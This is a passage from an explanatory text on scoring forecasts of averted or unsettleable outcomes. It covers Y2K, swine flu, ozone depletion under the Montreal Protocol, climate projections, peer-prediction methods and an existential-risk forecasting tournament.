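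The "unprepared" label was also unreliable. The Senate committee admitted that it had been hard to find out how far other countries depended on computers or how ready they were. Australia's Treasury was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risk, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Italy did spend money on preparation, though less than the United States. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 that put Y2K spending at about $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are only a rough measure of how much computing a country has, and the Americans had started spending years earlier, so the true gap was probably wider.

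Quiggin had two replies to the argument that latecomers copied others' work. If safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as people had warned, Italy could not have fixed the problem in a few months by copying. And if copying did work, Australia should have considered it instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

His first reply works against the claim about embedded chips. Engineers would have had to inspect or replace chips one by one, so shared protection was unlikely and Italy's escape is strong evidence against the claim. The reply is less convincing for business software, because one supplier's correction can protect thousands of customers. Small firms that bought the same accounting package are closer to the last row of the table than to the third.

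The second reply is sound advice for a single country, but not everyone can wait for someone else to develop the tools. Italy's experience shows roughly what a country risked by doing little while others did a lot. Koskinen's claim was about something no country experienced, a world in which everyone stopped working on the problem in early 1998.

Preparation may still have reduced the number of minor faults. The Senate committee's list includes surveys that found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain, and a report of malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France, where the official response had been slower. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so they are only weak evidence that preparation helped. American surveys before the New Year had found that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults, almost all of which they fixed without the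 public noticing. Quiggin takes this as evidence that waiting for failures and fixing them was a workable policy for most small firms.

### Date changes before 2000

A judge can also look at earlier dates when the same fault could have caused trouble. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new dates months before the New Year. Some people also predicted failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999, partly because programmers sometimes used 99 to mark the last record in a file. Both days passed without serious incident.

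Quiggin combined this with an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which left nearly twice as many for later. He knew of no failure in a critical system during 1999, so he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero such failures, even without further repairs.

This was a little too confident. If the true expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. Gartner's proportions would then have implied five or six more from 2000 onwards. Organisations probably also started by repairing the systems that would fail earliest, so the lack of critical failures in 1999 partly reflected preparation. Even so, five or six failures would have been far short of the collapse some people feared.

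The more serious problem is that accounting systems process future dates and many chips don't. A controller that reads only today's date can't misread 2000 as 1900 until 2000 arrives. A Gartner chart that the Senate committee reprinted showed embedded failures jumping at the New Year, while failures in other systems were spread over several years. The quiet financial years were therefore good evidence about business software but poor evidence about chips. People had to rely on the test results from late 1999 to judge the chips.

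Some business systems did fail early. In December 1999, card machines across Britain began rejecting valid cards because they checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales, according to a news report that Thomas quotes. The failures confirmed that the fault was real, but they fell far short of a national emergency.

Early date changes give forecasters time to revise their predictions before the outcome is known. Quiggin published his doubts in September 1999. In mid-December, Yardeni was still predicting a steep drop in economic growth, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2000).

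### The pandemic that reached nobody

A claim that the American swine flu programme of 1976 prevented a pandemic would clearly fail these checks. Early that year, a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccination began in October. Officials stopped the programme in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. By then, more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine.

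No pandemic followed, but vaccination can't have been the reason. The virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix, and it had disappeared months before anyone received the vaccine. Countries that vaccinated nobody also had no pandemic. Those in the southern hemisphere, such as Australia, had already been through their winter flu season when the American programme, which vaccinated about a fifth of the population, started in the autumn.

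Here nothing carried protection from the prepared country to the unprepared ones, as a software supplier's correction could for Y2K, so their escape is much stronger evidence than Italy's. It shows that the vaccine did not prevent a pandemic, but it doesn't show that the warning was foolish. Officials could reasonably have prepared even if the chance of a pandemic was only 10%, and they could have made and stored the vaccine without giving it to anyone until the virus reappeared.

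### Verdicts on the Y2K claims

People who warned that individual systems would fail were right, and repairs prevented many of those failures. Engineers had watched systems fail in tests, and some systems that nobody had fixed properly failed in the same way in 2000. Quiggin disputes how much the prevented failures would have mattered, but not that they would have occurred.

The forecast that chip failures would shut down power, water and transport was wrong. In tests, chips failed thousands of times less often than experts had expected, and countries that had checked few of them did not lose power.

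It is harder to judge what would have happened if nobody had repaired any business software. Thomas thinks companies depended on one another less tightly than people had feared, which would have limited the damage. But software at many banks, insurers and hospitals would have begun producing wrong results in the same few weeks, and there would have been too few programmers to help them all. That would probably have been costly, and some of the errors would have done as much harm as the one in Sheffield. None of the evidence supports Koskinen's claim that the world as people knew it would have ended.

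Yardeni's recession forecast was also wrong. His 70% already accounted for the repairs he expected, since he said he was no longer confident there was enough time to avoid a severe recession. A judge can therefore score the forecast, and its Brier score is a poor 0.49. The next American recession began in March 2001, after the end of a boom in internet shares and more than a year after his predicted slump was due to start.

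Yardeni could have claimed that his warning helped to prevent the slump. He had urged governments to set up "Y2K war councils", as American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug* reported, and hoped that a crash programme would soften the blow. One failed 70% forecast would not prove much anyway. But prevention can't explain why his mid-December 1999 forecast failed, because people had almost no time left to react. Forecasters at a Chicago Fed symposium had reached a better conclusion from similar evidence. They expected growth to continue in 2000 and did not consider Y2K a significant economic concern. Yardeni did not claim to have prevented anything. On 3 January he said that if the next few days went smoothly, "I'll say I was wrong."

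Whether the repairs were worth their cost is a separate question. The Senate committee defended the spending by arguing that the research available in 1998 and early 1999 made the risk of doing less look unacceptable. That is a fair defence of repairing critical systems, but not of everything organisations bought. Thomas himself says that suppliers forced some customers into unnecessary upgrades and sometimes refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. A cheaper programme would probably have repaired critical systems and any others that could give dangerous wrong answers unnoticed, and left the rest until they failed. Nobody knows how much it would have saved, because neither the Australian nor the American government published a proper comparison of costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, Quiggin looked back after 25 years and found that hardly anyone on either side had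 changed their mind.

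## Rebuilding the outcome without action from a tested model

No country can serve as a comparison for the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, the way Italy can for Y2K. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, spread around the globe within a few years of their release, so a country that banned them had much the same chlorine overhead as one that didn't. A judge therefore has to use a model to calculate what would have happened without a ban. She can trust the answer only if the model has passed tests whose results did not depend on what governments chose to do.

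### From a chemical prediction to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, as Newman, Oman and colleagues recount in *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009). CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower air, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

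Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The warning was a chain of forecasts, and scientists could test several of them quickly. James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air all along a voyage across the Atlantic, which showed that they persisted. Balloon flights in 1975 showed that CFCs became scarcer with height in the stratosphere, about as expected if sunlight was breaking them up there. The next year, researchers detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of the first step in chlorine's destruction of ozone. These results would have been the same whether or not any government restricted spray cans.

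A judge in 1984 could fairly have said that the mechanism was well supported but that the size of the eventual ozone loss was unknown. The US National Academy of Sciences had repeatedly estimated the eventual global loss if people kept releasing CFCs at a constant rate. Its estimate was about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates and adding other gases to the models.

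A year after the lowest of these estimates, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was about a third thinner each spring than in earlier decades. None of the official estimates had predicted this "ozone hole". The models included reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere and convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone as soon as the sun returns.

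Some scientists suspected other causes, either nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity or winds lifting ozone-poor air from below. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole to find the cause. They measured about a hundred times the normal amount of chlorine monoxide, and ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Nitrogen compounds were scarce, which counted against the solar theory.

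The forecasters of the 1970s therefore identified the right chemical and the right kind of damage, but missed where and how soon the worst of it would appear. Critics can fairly fault their models for that. The error does not support the view that the warnings were exaggerated, because the actual loss was much larger and earlier than officially estimated.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. Amendments from 1990 onwards turned the cut into a phase-out, so any credit for saving the ozone layer belongs to the amended treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026.

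### Simulating a world without the treaty

Newman and colleagues used a computer model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. They assumed that nobody regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and that production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Holes over the poles lasted all year. Ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere held steady until the early 2050s and then almost vanished within about five years, because the air there became cold enough for the cloud reactions seen in Antarctica. By 2060, sunburn-causing radiation in summer had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes.

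The 67% depends on economics as well as chemistry. At 3% a year, production grows tenfold in the 78 years between the treaty and 2065, but at 1% it only doubles. Both rates are defensible. Production of the two main CFCs had grown by more than 10% a year in the 1960s, but it levelled off after 1974, when consumers turned against spray cans and several governments banned them. Like RCP8.5, the simulation shows one possible world without a policy and does not estimate how likely that world was. The choice of rate matters less here, though, because slower growth would have delayed the damage without preventing it. CFCs last so long that even constant production would have kept chlorine rising for decades.

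The blog post *It's official* points out that CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, but the simulation also left out the effect of the extra CFCs on sea surface temperature. It did not fully account for how stronger ultraviolet light would change the chemistry of the air below the ozone layer. Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh addressed the first omission in 2012 by running a different model with an ocean that could warm. They too found that the ozone layer collapsed worldwide by the middle of the century. In their model the cloud reactions sped up the collapse but were not necessary for it, so the predicted collapse does not depend on reactions that nobody has observed in the tropics on such a scale.

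Simulating a shorter period gives firmer results. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) estimated only what the treaty had achieved by 2013. They ran their model twice using the winds and temperatures that weather services had recorded each year, first with the actual amounts of chlorine and bromine and then with the larger amounts expected without the treaty. Because the weather was the same in both runs, it could not explain the difference between them. They could also compare the first run with measured ozone year by year.

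Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled to about 15%. The unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole over the Arctic, with less than 120 Dobson units of ozone (100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level). Instruments at the South Pole measured a low of 105 units in October 2026, so northern countries would have been near a hole almost as deep as Antarctica's.

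Chipperfield and colleagues ran the tested model with 26 years of extra emissions, and Newman and colleagues with nearly 80. A judge should be close to certain that the treaty had prevented substantial ozone loss by 2013. She should also believe that unrestrained growth in emissions would eventually have been disastrous, but treat the two-thirds figure and the 2065 date as rough. Those results are far outside the range of past measurements, and the collapse in the tropics surprised even Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists who ran the simulation.

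### Is the argument circular?

A sceptic can object that these simulations rely on the same theory they are used to test. If CFCs were harmless, a model built on the assumption that they destroy ozone would still show that banning them had saved the ozone layer. Agreement between two such models would not answer the objection, since both contain the same chemistry.

The simulations alone could not answer the objection, but the theory also predicts what should happen in the real world, where countries did cut emissions. Chlorine should fall as emissions do, and Antarctic ozone loss should shrink as chlorine falls. A sceptic who thinks CFCs are harmless has no reason to expect ozone loss to shrink. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of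 the way back to their level before the hole. In 2018, Susan Strahan and Anne Douglass of NASA used satellite measurements of chlorine and ozone to show that winter ozone loss over Antarctica had shrunk by about 20% since 2005, roughly as the fall in chlorine implied. Researchers had now observed ozone loss growing as chlorine rose and shrinking as it fell.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor test of recovery, because the weather also affects it. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency. It was larger because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica had kept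 a larger area of air cold, not because CFCs had come back.

A better comparison allows for the weather. The NASA scientist Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the 2026 ozone hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. The hole's average extent was 9.6 million square miles, so it would have been roughly 10% to 20% larger. His estimate relies on a part of the theory that scientists have checked against decades of holes in warm and cold years.

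The models do not match the measurements perfectly. *Updated global and regional trends of stratospheric ozone profiles* (2026) reports that models predict a slightly stronger recovery in the upper stratosphere than instruments have measured. In the lower stratosphere, models and satellite data both show a decline in the tropics, but the models also show a slight rise at middle latitudes that is not clear in the measurements. These differences limit how precisely the treaty's effect in these regions can be estimated, but they are far too small to cast doubt on the Antarctic results.

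### When the inputs are wrong

Even a perfect model gives the wrong answer if people release more CFCs than it assumes. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, was falling only half as fast in the atmosphere as before 2012. Although governments had reported almost no production since 2010, the team concluded that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes more a year than before.

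Anyone whose prediction fails can blame secret factories, but other people could check this explanation, and the evidence supported it. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded polluted air arriving from eastern China, and researchers traced about half of the increase to that region. Environmental investigators found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. After the authorities cracked down, emissions fell back. The episode shows that scientists measured the inputs themselves rather than simply accepting what governments reported, though it provides little evidence about how much ozone chlorine destroys.

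Forecasters got a second input wrong. Factories may legally use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, and forecasters had assumed that only 0.5% of it escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) estimates that about 3.6% escapes, and feedstock production has been rising, although forecasters expected it to fall. If the leaks continue at this rate, the ozone layer at middle latitudes could recover about seven years late (range 6 to 11).

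Later forecasts of ozone recovery are less optimistic than earlier ones, though they don't all measure recovery in the same way. Live Science's *Climate Success Story* reported Newman as saying that ozone would return to 1980 levels by 2032. In 2015, Chipperfield and colleagues expected the Antarctic hole to end around 2050. The UN's 2022 assessment, as WMO summarises it, expected a return to 1980 levels around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies stay in place. To score the earlier forecasts fairly, a judge would have to find out how much of the delay came from unexpected emissions and how much from mistakes about chemistry or winds.

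The UN reviews the evidence on ozone depletion every four years, which gives judges a regular chance to do this. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the subjects of the latest review include trends in ozone-depleting substances and the effects of spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. The executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

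Such reviews need measurements, which are becoming harder to get. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported WMO's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and those that scientists infer from measurements of the air. HFC-23 matters more for the climate than for ozone, but the problem resembles that of CFC-11, except that nobody has yet found the cause.

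### Correcting a projection for what people did

Climate scientists use this separation of inputs from physics to score projections. A climate projection combines a forecast of what people will emit with a model of how the Earth will respond. Input-corrected scoring replaces the forecast emissions with actual emissions and then tests the model.

The main input is forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, air pollution, volcanoes and the sun. Over a few decades, warming is roughly proportional to forcing, so

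corrected projection = projected warming × (actual forcing ÷ assumed forcing).

In an invented example, a model predicts 0.3°C of warming from 0.6 units of forcing. People then emit less than expected, and forcing reaches only 0.4 units. The corrected projection is 0.3 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 0.2°C. If the world warms by 0.2°C, the model's physics was right, and the entire 0.1°C error came from the forecast of human action. The table shows two other possible outcomes.

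| Observed warming | Error of the original projection | Error from the inputs | Error from the physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2°C | 0.1°C too warm | 0.1°C too warm | None |
| 0.3°C | None | 0.1°C too warm | 0.1°C too cool |
| 0.1°C | 0.2°C too warm | 0.1°C too warm | 0.1°C too warm |

In the second row, the original projection looks perfect because two mistakes cancel out. The correction can therefore lower the score of a lucky forecast as well as raise the score of an unlucky one. A judge who applies it only to forecasts that missed will make models look better than they are.

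Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, applied the method to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. They compared each projection with temperatures from its publication to the end of 2017, so no modeller could have adjusted a model to fit those temperatures. The number of projections consistent with the observed warming rose from 10 before correction to 14 after it. This suggests that several apparent failures came mostly from wrong guesses about emissions.

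James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published the best-known of these projections in 1988, using three scenarios. In Scenario A, emissions kept growing exponentially. In Scenario B, growth slowed, and in Scenario C, governments cut emissions so sharply that greenhouse forcing stopped rising after 2000. Hansen called B the most plausible. Ten years later, the climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that the model had failed, but he compared the observed temperatures only with Scenario A, which emissions had not followed.

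Scenario B is the fairer test, but it also projected too much warming, about 50% more than the world experienced between 1988 and 2017, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many CFCs. The Montreal Protocol helped make the projection look wrong by cutting emissions of CFCs, which warm the planet. Once Hausfather and colleagues accounted for the actual forcing, the model's warming was consistent with observations.

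That result shows that Hansen's model did not greatly exaggerate the effect of greenhouse gases. But Hansen also said which scenario he found most plausible, and in doing so he misjudged what people would do. Atmospheric scientists have no special expertise in predicting that. Stolarski told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did, adding that he had been "pretty naive about the politics". A judge can give a forecaster a good score for physics and a poor one for politics, just as the water engineer received separate scores for the cut-offs and the council's vote.

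RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded from the study that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". The word "mostly" is needed because scientists can measure carbon dioxide very accurately but can only estimate how much the haze from burning coal and oil has cooled the planet. If the actual forcing in the invented example could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 units, the corrected projection could be anywhere from 0.15°C to 0.25°C, and a model with faulty physics might fall within that range by chance. A projection that is consistent with observations is therefore not necessarily accurate. Still, three of the 17 projections failed the test even after correction.

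The assumption of proportionality can also fail because the oceans take decades to warm, so temperatures keep rising for a while after forcing levels off. In a future like Scenario C, dividing the warming by the change in forcing would overstate the planet's sensitivity. In such cases it is better to rerun the old model with the actual inputs, if the code is still available.

### When the correction is fair

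Input correction can be abused, because a forecaster who is allowed to change the inputs after the event can usually find a change that makes the forecast look right. Three conditions guard against this.

The forecaster must have fixed the model in advance. Hausfather and colleagues met this condition by using published projections. The ozone simulations meet it less well, because scientists added the cloud reactions only after the hole had appeared. The models of the early 1980s lacked those reactions and would have failed. The later models should therefore get credit only for what they got right after the hole of 1985, such as the smaller losses as chlorine declined.

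Someone must also have measured the inputs independently of the result the judge is scoring. Montzka and colleagues worked out CFC-11 emissions from the amount of CFC-11 in the air, which is acceptable if the judge is scoring a forecast of ozone. If she were scoring a forecast of CFC-11 levels, the correction would guarantee a match. A climate modeller would have the same problem if they estimated the cooling from haze as the amount needed to explain the observed temperatures. The correction should also cover every important input, including those that would make the forecast look worse.

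Finally, the model must have performed well on data it wasn't built on, under conditions reasonably close to those it now simulates. Chipperfield and colleagues' estimate for 2013 comes much closer to meeting this condition than the simulation of the tropics in the 2050s does.

Few other dangers meet all three conditions as well as ozone depletion and global warming. Epidemic modellers can model how infections depend on contact between people, but the Covid-19 scenario hub found no good record of how much people kept apart. For Y2K, nobody had a tested model of how one company's computer failure would spread to others, so correcting the inputs would not have produced a reliable estimate.

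## Scoring forecasts when no outcome will ever settle them

A judge without a comparison group or a tested model can still compare forecasts with one another. She can reward forecasters for predicting what other skilled people will say, run a market that pays traders according to its own final forecast, or check one person's probabilities for contradictions. These methods also suit questions whose answers are too far off to wait for.

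### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person by how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

In an invented example, two teams of hydrologists estimate the chance that a town would have flooded if the council had not raised its levee. The second team's members answer 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, so their median is 60%. Each member of the first team gets a Brier score, with the second team's median in place of the outcome. An answer of 55% gets a penalty of (0.55 − 0.60)² = 0.0025, and an answer of 20% gets (0.20 − 0.60)² = 0.16.

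No hydrologist knows the median when she answers. If she expects the others to be competent and to have the same evidence, her best guess at the median is her own careful estimate. She therefore has a reason to do the work and report the result, even though nobody will ever learn whether the town would have flooded.

This reasoning fails if she knows something the others don't. If she finds an old flood record that convinces her the risk was only 20%, she will still score better by answering 60%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the record, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough of the team to move its median.

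Forecasters may also be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them are going to say zero, the third gains nothing by modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too if they want to win. The method therefore depends on recruiting at least some people who care about being right. Organisers also have to keep team membership secret, or friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers.

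### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as the oil price, Covid-19 deaths in India and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. In one group, the prizes went to the people with the most accurate forecasts. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The third group, a control, received its prizes by lottery.

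The median error was 0.19 standard deviations below the control group's median in the group rewarded for accuracy, and 0.18 below it in the reciprocal group. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the reciprocal group, at 0.29 against 0.19.

This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match experts as to match reality, but it is weaker evidence about questions that no outcome will settle. The superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy, so they still had a reason to predict the outcomes correctly, and everyone else was trying to match their forecasts. On a question that can't be settled, the panel has only other forecasters to match.

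The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted American Covid-19 deaths for 2020, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies. Karger and colleagues told them to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that nothing else changed. Otherwise, a forecaster might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. The water engineer avoided a similar problem by tying her forecast to a vote held before the spring rain.

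The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000. Both teams' combined forecasts put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, which fits a later study of European regions that found restrictions on large gatherings did little. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that this is partly because real orders were looser than the one they had described.

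The high correlation does not show that the ranking was right, since both teams read the same epidemic models and news reports. In one forecast that could be checked, the median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That was within the range they thought possible, but they underestimated the epidemic while being paid to agree with one another. If they expected too few deaths, they may also have underestimated how many lives each policy would save.

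In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something different from their beliefs, and estimated the difference at about 15% on average.

### Markets that settle themselves

Reciprocal scoring is one of the peer prediction methods, which pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. In the simplest version, people who can't see one another's answers have an incentive to report only what everyone already knows. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a market designed to bring out private knowledge as well.

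Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one of her own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else's payment is

r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the forecast before hers, q is her own and r is the final forecast. Suppose she moves the forecast from 50% to 60% and the market closes at 70%. She earns 0.7 × ln(1.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.8), or about 0.06. If she had moved it to 40% instead, she would have lost about 0.10, and if she had left it at 50%, she would have earned nothing.

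The judge uses the final forecast in place of the truth because the last forecaster has seen what everyone before her reported. The flat fee ensures that the judge never scores anyone against a forecaster who comes too soon after her, which could reward lying. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a forecaster whose evidence puts an event at 49%, although different evidence would have put it at 99%. If the judge scored her against the next person, who knows almost nothing, she could claim 99%, the next person would believe her, and both would look confident and correct. But if enough people with evidence of their own come between her and the final forecast, they will correct the lie and her score will suffer.

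Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Their proof makes several demands on the forecasters:

- They are rational, care only about their average payment and start from the same beliefs.
- Different private evidence always leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
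- Everyone has at least some useful evidence, but nobody's is conclusive.
- Each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, once the truth is taken as given.

Independent evidence is the hardest condition to meet when the danger is large and unfamiliar. Two hydrologists who read the same flood map don't have separate evidence, as they would if each had measured a different stretch of river. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets also need independent evidence to guarantee honesty. But an ordinary market eventually pays out on what happened, so traders who all relied on a faulty map would lose money.

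Honesty is also only one of several equilibria. If everyone expects all later forecasters to say 50% whatever they know, the market will close at 50%, and anyone who moves the forecast to 60% will lose about 0.02. Everyone therefore repeats the same uninformative answer. Srinivasan and colleagues can't rule this out, but their payment rule makes it unattractive, because people who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing. Anna, Bob and Charlie, by contrast, would win their full prize if they all said zero. In other equilibria, everyone reverses the meaning of the question and reports 20% when they believe 80%.

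*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, is sceptical of a simpler design in which a market pays out at its own closing price. Traders would be buying something worth only what the next buyer will pay, as in a financial bubble. The survey mentions one market that ended this way, where people bet on whether researchers could repeat published findings. The repeat studies took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices, which had correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so the case does not show that self-resolving markets work. Srinivasan and colleagues say that their own design still needs testing on real forecasters.

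### Checking forecasts for contradictions

A judge can check whether a single forecaster's numbers are consistent. The water engineer put the chance of cut-offs at 5% with the cap and 50% without it, and the chance that the vote would approve the cap at 70%, so her overall chance of cut-offs had to be 18.5%. If she had published 10% instead, at least one of her four numbers would have been wrong, and the judge could have known this in January.

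*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such contradictions by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose the engineer will buy or sell, at her own probabilities, contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A bettor takes the following steps:

1. He buys a contract on cut-offs from her for 10 cents.
2. He sells her a contract on cut-offs with the cap for 5 cents and one on cut-offs without the cap for 50 cents. They cancel whichever of these two bets doesn't apply after the vote. Any payments for cut-offs now balance out, so he loses 5 cents if the cap passes and gains 40 cents if it fails.
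3. He buys 0.45 of a contract on the cap passing, at 70 cents for a full contract. This earns him 13.5 cents if the cap passes and costs him 31.5 cents if it fails.

He makes 8.5 cents either way, which is the gap between 18.5% and 10%.

A consistency check needs no other forecasters and no outcome, so it works even for a single event in the distant future. But it doesn't show which number is wrong, and it is easy to pass. An engineer who gave a 1% chance of cut-offs with the cap, 10% without it and 3.7% overall would be consistent, even though she disagreed completely with her colleague about the danger.

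### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The score depended on these predictions about others, so participants could disagree with the majority without lowering their score. But the score gave them no direct reason to make their own forecasts accurate.

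The table shows the median forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, or reduce the population to below 5,000.

| Forecasters | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| All who answered | 3% (29 people) | 0.38% (88 people) |
| The fifth who best predicted others' forecasts | 0.24% (5 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. If people who are good at this also tend to be good at predicting events, this is evidence for the lower figures. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. And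 the low figure for the best-scoring experts comes from only five people.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) add in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That would lower their reciprocal scores, but it doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong about AI. Someone could be right about a danger and still make this mistake by assuming that others saw it too. Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely changed either side's views.

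A survey after the tournament allows a rough consistency check. The 78 superforecasters who replied had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They put it at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. A person who held both views could consistently give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, because 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. If she thought the chance was 50%, her estimate of the overall risk would have to be at least 0.5%. A judge can apply this test only to individuals, because the median forecasts on different questions may come from different people.

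By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked whether people who had been accurate so far held particular views about long-range risks. It found no significant relationship, and all the correlations were close to zero. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall. Their records therefore give a judge little reason to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

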